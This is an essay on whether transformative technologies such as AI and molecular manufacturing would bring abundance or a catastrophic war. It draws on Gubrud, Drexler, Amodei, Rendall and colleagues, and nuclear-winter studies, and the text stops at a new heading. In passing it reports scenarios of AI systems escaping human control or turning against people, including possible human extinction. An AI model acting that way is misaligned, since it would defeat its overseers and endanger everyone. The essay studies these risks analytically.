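# War over Advanced Technology, or Abundance: What Decides Between Them

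## Why the same technology could bring plenty or war

Some technologies make many kinds of things cheaper at once, including weapons. Nuclear energy, artificial intelligence, and molecular manufacturing (the proposed building of products atom by atom with machines that can also copy themselves) have led people to expect either great wealth or a ruinous war. Some argue that states will race for the weapons and that the race will end in a war that kills a large share of humanity. Others argue that the wealth will remove most of what states fight over. Both predictions assume a steep fall in the cost of making things, but they differ on what governments and societies will do next.

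Goods and weapons often come from the same process. Fritz Haber's method for making ammonia from air, which German industry adopted shortly before the First World War, gave farmers fertiliser and the army explosives. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium. Molecular manufacturing, which nobody has yet achieved, would have hardly any separate civilian version, because the same machine would build houses, missiles and more machines. If every machine copied itself once a day, a single one would become about a billion in thirty days. AI is similar in one respect, since software that can do an engineer's work can do it for a tractor maker or a drone maker, and extra copies cost little.

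Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year and spend 4 of them on arms. One gets the new technology first, and its output rises tenfold to 1,000. It can now spend 100 on arms, as much as its rival's entire output, and still leave its citizens 900 to live on, more than nine times what they had before. The same growth that enriches its citizens gives its neighbours good reason to be frightened. If both countries had got the technology in the same year, both would be rich and neither would have gained on the other, although each could do the other far more damage. Falling costs also allow newcomers to acquire weapons. Latiff (2022), a former US military officer, observes in the book excerpt *Urges to violence* that cost is no longer a barrier for some weapons.

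Abundance here means a many-fold rise in what people can produce, enough to make nearly everyone much richer than today. Collective disaster means a war that kills a large share of humanity, directly or through its after-effects.

### The terms of the argument

A decisive advantage is a lead in capability large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, with losses it would accept. Outspending them is not enough. Latiff quotes figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for 2019, when the United States spent $732 billion on its military, 38 per cent of the world total, and Russia spent $65 billion. Russia could still have destroyed American cities in reply to any attack. To gain a decisive advantage over Russia, a state would need something like the ability to find and sink every Russian missile submarine, destroy the missiles on land,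 and shoot down any that Russia still managed to launch.

Two sides are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, as the United States and the Soviet Union could for much of the Cold War.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm too. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet ballistic missiles. Latiff recalls that many scientists thought it a fantasy. But a working shield would have allowed Washington to strike without much fear of retaliation, and Soviet planners had to consider that possibility whatever Reagan intended.

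Strategists distinguish two kinds of stability. Arms-race stability exists when a state gains little by building weapons faster than its rival. If two states each have enough missiles hidden at sea to ruin the other, a hundred more change very little. Crisis stability exists when a state gains little by striking first in a confrontation. Bombers parked in rows on an open airfield undermine it because an enemy who attacks first can destroy them on the ground, which tempts their owner to launch them early. Two states can have one kind of stability without the other. If their missiles are well hidden now, but each hopes to perfect a missile shield within ten years, neither gains by attacking in a current crisis, but both have a strong motive to build.

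Preventive war is war begun now because the enemy is expected to be stronger later. The classic case is Sparta's war against Athens, which Thucydides attributed to Athens' growing power and the fear it caused. A preemptive attack is one begun because the enemy is thought to be about to attack. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel bombed Egypt's airfields while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. Hiding missiles well removes much of the reward for a preemptive attack. It does less to discourage preventive war, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent in five years is not much reassured by having a safe one today. The rising state cannot easily reassure it either, because a promise not to use future strength is hard to believe when nobody will be able to enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment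 problem.

### From the atomic bomb to AI

In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck wrote to the US Secretary of War. Their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the *Franck Report*, said that the only reason to treat nuclear power differently from other work in physics was that states could use it for political pressure in peace and "sudden destruction in war". The committee predicted that the American monopoly could not last more than a few years and that, without effective international control, a nuclear arms race was certain. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

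The US government tried to design such a control. In March 1946 Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, officially titled *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They had been instructed to look for arrangements that would prevent destructive uses of atomic energy and promote beneficial ones. They rejected a complete ban, arguing in the chapter on constructive uses that enforcing it with inspectors all over the world would exceed human endurance and give no security. They hoped instead to use scientific curiosity to help build the safeguards. Acheson's committee recommended the plan as the framework with the best prospects for both security and peaceful development. Verification, which means checking that each party keeps an agreement, was thus a central difficulty from the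 start.

Nine years later, now that hydrogen bombs existed, the choice had become starker. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell, Einstein and colleagues (1955) wrote that the way lay open to "a new Paradise" and that the alternative was "the risk of universal death". This paradise depended on people giving up war rather than on any particular invention. They doubted that an agreement to ban the bombs would hold, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out, but they still welcomed one as a first step. They expected a ban to improve what strategists call crisis stability, because if each side believed the other had complied, both would have less fear of a surprise attack like the one on Pearl Harbor.

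AI researchers later took up the astronomer Carl Sagan's version of this idea. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a 1978 magazine article, Sagan argued that a society even slightly behind ours would have no radio astronomy, so any signal from space would most probably come from a civilisation far ahead of us. A single message would therefore prove that a civilisation can survive what he called technological adolescence, a period of national hatreds, nuclear arsenals and shortages. He thought the message might even contain instructions for getting through it.

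Sagan thought that if a long search found nothing, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters. That inference is shaky because, as he suggested earlier in the same article, advanced civilisations might deliberately leave others alone, or people might not recognise their works. Receiving one message also wouldn't show how often civilisations survive. The lasting part of his idea is that the danger runs from when a species acquires great powers until it learns to live with them.

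The engineer Eric Drexler described a technology that might make people many times richer, which nuclear energy never did. In *Engines of creation*, Drexler (1986) observed that what people can do depends on what they can build, and expected progress in molecular engineering and artificial intelligence to yield tiny machines controlled by microscopic computers. People could use these machines to bring wealth or poverty, health or sickness, peace or war. Drexler has since argued that plenty on this scale would weaken the motives for conflict. The physicist Mark Gubrud, in a paper on nanotechnology and security in the Foresight Institute's archives, warned that relying on "peace through strength" was leading toward another world war.

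On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026). It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The essay deals with the dangers of the technology, after his earlier *Machines of Loving Grace* described the hopeful outcome, with advances in biology, economic development and world peace.

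Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of some 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and working about ten times as fast as people. The same workforce that could cure diseases could also design drones and plan military campaigns. If one state's military owned it and other states had nothing comparable, he writes, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. He also worries about AI systems that turn against people, terrorists with expert help, dictatorships that nobody can overthrow, and mass unemployment.

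Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI could either improve or worsen relations between great powers. Growth might ease tensions, scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, and AI might help to monitor arms agreements. But a race for the technology might leave each side unsure how strong the other is, afraid of falling behind, and with less time to decide in a crisis. Along with the familiar risks of losing an arms race or stumbling into a war, they warn that people might lose control of the technology itself, a risk the nuclear age did not have.

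### How near the AI version is

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people; superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to them. He said AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and speeding up work on the company's next systems, and that it might be one or two years from building its own successors without help. He thought that what he calls powerful AI, which exceeds Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, could arrive in as little as one to two years, though it could take considerably longer. Amodei sees this work from the inside, but he runs Anthropic, whose value depends on his forecast,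 so his account calls for some caution. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates have shortened quickly since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade while a few maintain that it already exists. More than half of the experts surveyed gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI overtaking people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

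### Four views and where they part

People who take these prospects seriously disagree about what follows. Some expect rivals to race into collective disaster, while others expect abundance to remove the reason to fight. Some accept the race and want their own side to win it, as Donald Trump does with his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Others want the rivals to restrain one another through threats or an agreement with verification.

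Founders Pledge, which advises donors, examines seven ways that competition between great powers over technology could alter the risk of catastrophe in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. Good evidence is scarce for all seven. The organisation concludes that more intense competition probably raises the risk through most of them, but it is unsure how large the effects are and, for some, whether they raise or lower the risk.

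Much of the disagreement is about a few questions of fact. The first is whether any state could turn a lead in AI or manufacturing into a decisive advantage before its rivals copied or countered it. That depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with a given technology. The second is whether a rival that saw such a lead coming would start a preventive war, or hesitate because it doubted the threat and feared nuclear retaliation. The third is whether wealth makes states more peaceful. It may not, because some of what they compete for, such as rank and power, is a positional good, whose value depends on having more of it than others, and more production cannot put every state first. The last is which institutions within a country, and which arrangements between countries, would lead governments to use such a technology for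 production rather than conquest.

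## The case that a race for weapons ends in mass death

Those who expect collective disaster seldom think that anybody will choose it. They describe a series of steps, each of which could look prudent to the government that takes it:

1. A technology that could multiply military production comes within a few years' reach of several states.
2. Each of them fears that a rival will get far enough ahead to disarm it.
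3. They race to develop the technology, and then to build weapons with it.
4. The new weapons make older deterrents, above all nuclear missiles, less credible.
5. In a confrontation, the side that strikes first gains a large advantage.
6. War breaks out before the technology matures and the balance of power settles.
7. The war kills a large share of humanity.

The argument holds only if all seven of its parts are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all seven were true would be about 20%. That would still be a frightening chance of mass death, so the argument matters even if there is considerable doubt about its parts.

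Mark Gubrud gave the fullest version of this argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft conference paper. Pentagon planners at the time thought that "global peer competitors" might appear between 2005 and 2025, and they meant to stay ahead of any that did. Gubrud thought the planners had learned the wrong lesson from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States and its allies defeated an outnumbered army whose equipment was a generation old. He asked what would happen when two sides with equally advanced weapons faced each other.

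### Why the fear of a lead is enough

In 1997 nobody was close to building molecular machines, so nobody was racing to build them. Gubrud expected a race to start once self-copying machines seemed about five years' work away. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead, and others would join, including Russia, China, India and Israel. He assumed that getting the technology earlier would cost far more. The United States would have to spend a great deal to get it a few years before its nearest rivals, while countries that could never afford a Manhattan Project might get it not long after. Several states would probably get it at about the same time.

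He therefore thought a decisive advantage unlikely. Nuclear weapons would remain a strong deterrent until the new machines were very refined, and even then politicians might not dare to attack a large arsenal. The leaders of a democracy would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war, even against a rival that had lost its nuclear weapons.

The argument can survive these concessions because states also arm against dangers they consider unlikely. Gubrud believed that a state with a big enough lead could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties if nobody used nuclear weapons. He called the rivals' fear of such a lead the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. A government that cannot see into a rival's laboratories must weigh a small chance of losing its independence against the cost of building more weapons. If machines that copy themselves do most of the work, that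 cost is low, and the government will build the weapons even if it thinks the danger remote. The result is a security dilemma, which can arise even if neither side thinks a decisive victory likely.

The argument's weak spot is an earlier step, developing the machines. Weapons would be cheap once the machines existed, but Gubrud expected the research to cost billions of dollars. He thought scepticism would hold budgets down unless a threat appeared like the one that drove the wartime atomic bomb project. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Chris Phoenix, research director of a think tank called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, as having "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades. He thought it might take only ten years. Fifteen years later, Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that it did not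 exist and might not be feasible. If it isn't feasible, the argument has to start from some other technology. Gubrud thought that AI able to run factories and plan battles might lead to essentially the same dilemmas without any molecular machines.

### What an hour's delay would cost

Gubrud thought that a molecular machine might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. If two states begin with equal stocks of such machines and double them at that rate, a state that starts fifteen minutes late has half as many as its rival. A state that starts an hour late has missed four doublings, so its rival has sixteen times as many. After a two-hour delay, the ratio is 256 to one. In general, if T is the copying time and d is the delay, the early starter leads by 2^(d/T) to one.

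An early starter's lead does not last. Suppose each side begins with one tonne of machines, doubles it every fifteen minutes, and has raw materials for about a million tonnes. The early starter reaches that limit in five hours. Its rival, which began an hour later, has about 65,000 tonnes by then and reaches the limit an hour after that. The early starter therefore holds a sixteen-fold lead for four hours and loses it over the next hour. If it wants to use the lead, it must attack almost at once, and its rival can work this out too. An arms race that rewards speed so heavily therefore also tempts both sides to strike first. Gubrud thought that an advantage of only a few to one might make a strike look safe, and at this rate of copying a state gains a three-to-one advantage by starting twenty-four minutes early.

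Much depends on the copying time of fifteen minutes. Gubrud himself said that early systems would be slower and would need special facilities, purer raw materials and more energy. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Mike Treder, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described portable appliances that make their own weight in products every day. If one appliance can build another, the stock doubles once a day, and a side that starts an hour late is about 3 per cent behind. The table gives the early starter's lead for these two copying times and, purely for comparison, for a copying time of one year.

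| Copying time | Rival starts an hour late | Rival starts a day late | Rival starts a month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | Early starter has already run out of materials | Early starter has already run out of materials |
| One day | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | About a billion to 1, if materials last |
| One year | Almost equal | 1.002 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |

The bottom row is closer to a world where AI runs ordinary factories. Gubrud counted any fully automated system of production as potentially self-copying, but he expected the cycle to be much slower than for molecular machines. If each cycle took a year, nobody would go to war over a month's delay. A three-year delay would still give the leading state an eight-to-one advantage, but the other state would have had three years to notice that it was behind.

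Gubrud doubted that governments that owned such machines would refrain for long from using them to build weapons, because each state would know that its rivals could multiply their arsenals in days at little cost. People had foreseen a nuclear disaster too, and the superpowers still aimed thousands of missiles at each other.

### When nobody can be sure of a deterrent

Treder believed that the certainty of mutual destruction and the dependence of nations on one another's trade had prevented a third world war since 1945. He expected molecular manufacturing to weaken both. Gubrud also expected trade to shrink, but concentrated on the nuclear deterrent. Machines could dig deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps in days, and produce missile interceptors in almost any number. Devices the size of tiny insects could enter a rival's territory and wait there to disable its weapons. A state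 that found them would not know whether they were there to spy or to begin an attack.

Gubrud expected nuclear states that lagged in technology to respond by building more warheads and hiding them better. He estimated that a country with the resources of the United States could make hundreds of thousands with existing methods, and he could easily imagine millions if molecular machines built them. States might also add radiological weapons, because radiation disables very small machines. These weapons spread radioactive material over whole regions and would kill whatever lived there.

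So the deterrent might grow enormously while its owners trusted it less. The argument works even if the new weapons cannot defeat nuclear missiles, as long as leaders cannot tell, in a given month, whether their missiles would get through.

Secrecy would make this worse. Nuclear programmes need huge plants that other countries can watch. According to Treder, a state with molecular manufacturing could test designs cheaply and then produce vast numbers of weapons overnight, so its neighbours could hardly know what they would soon face. He thought this uncertainty might make states cautious, but could also tempt them to attack early.

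### Why mixed forces reward surprise

Gubrud thought that nothing as large as a missile submarine could hide in a sea full of cheap sensors. In an advanced arms race, both sides would fill the oceans and near-Earth orbit with small armed machines. No state owns those places, so the machines would move among one another with no front line between them.

The attacker can send its machines a coded order shortly before an attack, so that they all fire at the same instant at the enemies nearest to them. The victim's machines can warn one another only after the first shots. These warnings can travel no faster than light, and in practice they are slower because each machine has to process the message and pass it on. As more machines fill the same space, each is closer to its nearest enemy, and an attack takes less time.

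For illustration, suppose machines are one kilometre apart on average and a projectile flies at one kilometre a second. The projectile takes a second to reach its target, while a radio warning covers 10,000 kilometres in about a thirtieth of a second, so machines far from the first shots have time to react. If both sides deploy a million times as many machines in the same volume, the average gap shrinks to ten metres, and the projectile takes only a hundredth of a second. Distant machines are then hit before the warning reaches them. In orbit, where Gubrud expected weapons that strike at or near the speed of light, the attacker would have an even greater advantage.

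The logic is weaker on land, where each side's forces stay behind a border and Gubrud expected the time needed for an attack to become extremely short but not approach zero. A surprise attack that destroys the victim's forces at sea and in orbit also leaves its homeland intact, along with any nuclear weapons there. He admitted that these weapons ought to deter the attack, and that a commander might hope to confine the fighting to contested zones. But he thought it more likely that "a war would find a way to start itself". That is a judgement about how people behave under pressure, and it doesn't follow from how quickly weapons can strike at sea.

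One rival would also have better computers, machines that copied themselves faster, or more territory. Gubrud suggested that the weaker side might begin to arm in secret and then feel compelled to use its lead before losing it. The stronger side might launch a preventive war because it saw the other catching up.

### Whether war comes before things settle

Gubrud used the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent. Throughout the 1950s the United States stood ready to launch a massive nuclear first strike if a major war seemed inevitable. Then long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack to minutes, which made Soviet missiles in Cuba seem worth a direct confrontation. Kennedy did not follow his top military advisers, who wanted to attack the island at once. The Soviet commander there had standing orders to respond to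 such an attack with tactical nuclear weapons.

The crisis shows that a new technology can bring two states close to a war neither wants. Yet the superpowers survived those years, and by Gubrud's account they came to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war. He expected worse next time because the changes would come faster, involve more competitors and lead to no stable stalemate. He also thought states would have more to quarrel over, because the machines would open the seabed, Antarctica and space to large-scale mining and construction.

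He also argued that if states go on threatening one another, chance will bring a global war sooner or later. How likely that is depends on how long the threats last: a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, but to less than 10 per cent over a ten-year transition. The annual risk would have to be about 7 per cent to make war more likely than not within those ten years. Gubrud's mechanisms are reasons to think the risk would rise, but they do not establish how high it would be.

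### Deaths without a war between states

Drexler had considered the same machines eleven years earlier, in a chapter of *Engines of Creation* called "Engines of Destruction". He too thought that a state might use them to build a decisive force very quickly. But he worried as much about dangers that could arise without a war. Self-copying machines able to live off the natural world might escape and crowd out living things. A government whose machines did all the work and fighting would no longer need its people and might get rid of them.

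*Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, begins its list of dangers with a fast-moving arms race that leads to global war, ahead of economic disruption and worldwide oppressive government. In *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, Treder (2006) compared two kinds of war. If only one side had the new weapons, the war might end very quickly and leave the victor in command of the world. If all sides had them, it could last a relatively long time and kill billions. If this is right, the near-simultaneous arrival that Gubrud thought most likely would be the deadlier case, and spreading the technology evenly would lower the danger of conquest but raise the possible death toll.

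Treder also feared rival groups inside countries. If small factions could arm themselves as states do now, countries might suffer repeated coups and civil wars, and break up into hostile tribes.

In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines he expects to surpass human minds by a factor of trillions of trillions. People he calls Cosmists want to build them, almost as a religious act. Terrans want to stop the Cosmists because artilects might come to regard people as pests and wipe them out. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding parts to their brains, and Terrans see little difference between Cyborgs and the machines.

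De Garis expects the quarrel to grow as household robots get smarter every year and the industry that makes them becomes the largest in the world. Political parties form around the quarrel, and then opponents of the industry assassinate company heads and burn robot factories. The Terrans know they would lose once the artilects exist, so before then they seize the world government that de Garis expects to exist by mid-century and begin to exterminate their enemies. The Cosmists have anticipated this and are ready to fight back.

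In both this war and Gubrud's, one side must strike before a window closes or lose its chance for good, but the two wars otherwise have little in common. Rival states both want the weapon, and a state that feels threatened can try to match its rival. Terrans do not want anyone to have the machines, so a balance of power would not address their fear. They also live in the same countries as their opponents. Competition between the American and Chinese militaries is one reason people build artilects in this story, but ending that competition would not end the quarrel. The Terrans may also feel justified in doing terrible things, because they believe they are killing millions to save billions.

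De Garis estimates the death toll by extending a graph of past wars. The Napoleonic Wars killed about a million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 50 to 100 million, so he expects a major war late this century to kill billions. A handful of points cannot support this forecast. An exponential curve through one million deaths in 1815 and 75 million in 1945 reaches roughly nine billion by 2090, more than the number of people now alive. The same curve would put a major war in 2020 at about a billion deaths, but no war since 1945 has come near the Second World War's toll. His starting figures also vary. The paper gives about 300 million political deaths in the twentieth century, while his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* gives about 200 million.

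When de Garis asks audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split somewhere between 60–40 and 40–60. These votes are better evidence that people disagree than that they would kill over the question. He reports that most of the voters are torn, as he is himself.

### The argument restated for AI

Rendall and colleagues apply the argument about rivalry between states to superintelligence. They start from an intelligence explosion, rather than machines that double every few minutes. In such an explosion, AI systems help create better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. A state that went through one first might pull far ahead before others could respond. As in Gubrud's argument, the mere possibility of this could set off an intense security dilemma.

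Rendall and colleagues also still see a threat to nuclear deterrence. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But they note that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch in a crisis. Weaker states that were falling further behind might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

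Miscalculation plays a larger part in their account than in Gubrud's. A government can count a rival's missiles, but it cannot count AI in the same way, and tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments might therefore both expect to win a war. One of them might enter the confrontation without knowing how much a secret cyberattack had already weakened it. They also identify Taiwan as a likely place for the war to begin, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China and the United States are already at odds over it.

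Rendall and colleagues are much less sure than Gubrud that anyone would attack. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Spies might copy any breakthrough before its owner could exploit it. They also question whether the race has begun, since China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence and most talk of a race comes from the United States.

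Rendall and colleagues counter these doubts with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war. A government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Disbelief would then prevent war only while there was little to fear. They conclude that a race would make war more likely, a weaker claim than Gubrud's prediction that a runaway crisis would probably end in war. They do not estimate how many people such a war would kill. When they write of human extinction, they mean extinction caused by AI that escapes control.

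### How many people would die

A war with advanced weapons need not kill a large share of humanity. Machines might destroy one another at sea and in orbit while most people survived on land. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke see a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe where military AI intersects with nuclear weapons, and they describe six ways in which it could make nuclear escalation more likely. Nuclear war is also the case for which researchers have estimated deaths in detail.

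Most of the deaths in those estimates come from hunger. If soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere, above the clouds and rain, it can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground until crops fail. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people each country could still feed. The table shows three of their cases.

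| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | Further people without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two cases represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between the United States and Russia. In the largest case, calories from the main crops fall by about 90 per cent within three or four years. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops and that governments fail to replace the lost harvests with new sources of food. Those assumptions raise the death totals, but the totals leave out deaths from fallout and from the collapse of hospitals and water supplies.

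Later work supports the agricultural part. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025), at Pennsylvania State University, simulated maize harvests at thousands of sites and found that world maize production would fall by about 7 per cent with 5 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere and by about 80 per cent with 150 million. They also found that farmers could recover some of the loss by planting varieties that mature faster in the cold.

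Researchers disagree more sharply about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fire after a single 15-kiloton explosion and applied the result to a war with 100 such weapons. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and they found no nuclear winter. Alan Robock and colleagues (2019), whose earlier work had predicted severe effects from a war of that size, replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel and that the simulation ended too soon. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere when there was little fuel, but rose high enough to cool the climate for several years when there was much more.

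Soot that reaches the stratosphere tends to stay there. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose that high, sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it further, and satellites could follow the plume for months. But nobody has measured how much soot a modern city of concrete and steel would send up after a nuclear explosion. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 caused a firestorm, while the bombing of Nagasaki did not.

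The dispute mainly affects whether the estimated death toll is in the hundreds of millions or the billions. Even if no soot reached the stratosphere, the largest war in the table would kill about 360 million people directly, more than four per cent of everyone alive, and the loss of trade in fuel, fertiliser and medicines would kill many more. If the soot rises as Xia and colleagues assume, most of humanity could starve, including people in countries that took no part in the war.

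These estimates fit a near-future war over AI better than a war fought with molecular machines, because a war over AI would involve roughly today's nuclear arsenals. The climate studies don't cover arsenals anywhere near millions of warheads. Molecular manufacturing might also save lives, since Treder expected it to bring highly efficient greenhouses and Gubrud expected deep shelters for whole populations. Whether these helped would depend on how many a country had built before the war.

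## The case that plenty removes the reason to fight

Eric Drexler, whose molecular machines Gubrud expected to lead to war, thinks a large enough gain in production would change what governments want. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a London conference, Drexler (2018) asked why rivals should fight over what exists today if cooperation would soon give each of them hundreds of times as much. He returned to the argument in a 2024 essay of the same title.

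Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a range of futures that nearly everyone alive today would strongly prefer to the present. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler expects AI to make these futures achievable by automating research and development, including the research that produces better AI, until machines can provide almost any service that people can.

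### Dividing a thousandfold gain

When the total is fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss. Drexler thinks policymakers still see the world roughly this way because growth has always been slow. At his figure of 3.5 per cent a year for the world economy, output takes about twelve years to grow by half and about two centuries to grow a thousandfold.

Suppose two countries, A and B, each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows to 1.5 and A takes 90 per cent of it, B is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had, and has a strong reason to resist. If the total grows to 1,000 and A takes 90 per cent, B has 100, two hundred times what it had. B would still rather have 500, but it would no longer be fighting to avoid ruin.

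A's motives change too. Drexler assumes that extra resources matter less the more one has. He measures their value on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

The following figures only illustrate his assumptions. Let the total grow from 1 to Q, and let value be the natural logarithm (ln) of what a country holds. If the countries split the total equally, each goes from 1/2 to Q/2, a gain of ln Q. If A takes 90 per cent, it goes from 1/2 to 0.9Q, a gain of ln Q + ln 1.8, or about ln Q + 0.588. A therefore gains about 0.588 more by taking 90 per cent than by splitting equally, whatever the value of Q.

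Now suppose that A might fail, and that failure would leave it where it began. If p is the chance of failure, grabbing is the better choice when (1 − p)(ln Q + 0.588) is greater than ln Q, that is, when p is below 0.588 / (ln Q + 0.588).

| Growth of the total | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90 per cent | Grabbing pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
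| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 100-fold | 4.61 | 5.19 | 11% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 7.8% |

A government that saw a 30 per cent chance of failure would gamble if the total were about to rise by half, but not if it were about to rise tenfold or more, because it would then be risking much more for the same bonus. A government that put its chance of failure at 5 per cent would gamble in every row of the table. So plenty restrains rivals who doubt that they would win, but it would not restrain a government that was nearly sure of winning, as one with a decisive advantage would be.

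### What the arithmetic depends on

The restraint depends on the assumption that a failed grab forfeits the growth. If the loser instead still receives a tenth of the enlarged total, the share it had meant to leave its rival, then ln Q cancels out of the comparison, and grabbing is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is below 27 per cent, however large the total becomes. Drexler expects conflict to put the gains at risk, perhaps through destruction on a global scale. That is a fair assumption about a long war between nuclear powers, but it is less safe for a quick disarming strike that would leave most of the factories standing.

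A logarithm may also be the wrong measure of how much resources are worth to people. Drexler concedes in a note that most people would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune they had just received. If so, the case for restraint is stronger than the table suggests. If the value of resources levels off faster, for instance as minus one divided by holdings, then after a thousandfold rise grabbing is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 0.04 per cent. But if a leader values each unit as much as the last, as a general counting missiles might, grabbing is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below 44 per cent. A government that wants resources for its citizens' comfort therefore has much more reason to share than one that wants them for power.

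The argument also requires leaders to consider all the growth in a single decision. Drexler notes that a series of small decisions differs from one decision about a transformed world. If output rises by 30 per cent a year and leaders look only one year ahead, grabbing is worthwhile each year if the chance of failure is below 69 per cent. Over ten years the same growth multiplies output almost fourteenfold, and for leaders who look that far ahead, grabbing is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 18 per cent.

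### Status, power and safety

Drexler is also optimistic because people can have enough of some things, and because many people can use the same information at once without depriving one another. He argues that growth could end poverty without changing anyone's relative status. In his talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That might reassure those already on top, but it offers nothing to a country that wants to rise. He admits that growth doesn't solve the problem of people who value having power over others.

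Safety is an even harder problem, because in the example B has become very rich with 100, but A has 900 and can outspend it nine to one on weapons. Drexler replies that defence can be made stable even between very unequal parties, so one country's wealth need not threaten another. Truly defensive systems would offer a way out of the security dilemma, because neither side could mistake them for preparations to attack. He would combine them with what he calls structured transparency, which would let countries check particular facts about each other without seeing everything.

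Drexler asserts his claim about defence more than he argues for it. The 2024 essay describes the question as central to whether a Paretotopian outcome is possible, but leaves the details aside and calls for more investigation. Gubrud instead pictures small armed machines mingling in the oceans and in orbit, where whoever fires first has a large advantage. If Drexler is wrong about defence, B may have to fight for a larger share even though it has no material need for one.

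He also does not think the prospect of plenty will be enough to prevent war. Ancient tribes fought over land because they lived off it. War has since acquired other causes, such as religion and grievance, but he expects the effects of that early competition to persist even if the competition disappears. Leaders would also have to see the change coming, and in 2018 he complained that none of the technologies he considered realistic seemed credible to policymakers. He proposed that unofficial diplomats and planners start with more modest assumptions, such as very cheap solar power and widespread automation, and draft agreements that would suit the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and the rural poor. Governments would then have agreements ready to adopt when events discredited the old policies, and each would know that the others knew about them. He thought a quarrel over resources in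 the South China Sea would look absurd by then.

### Plenty as an inducement

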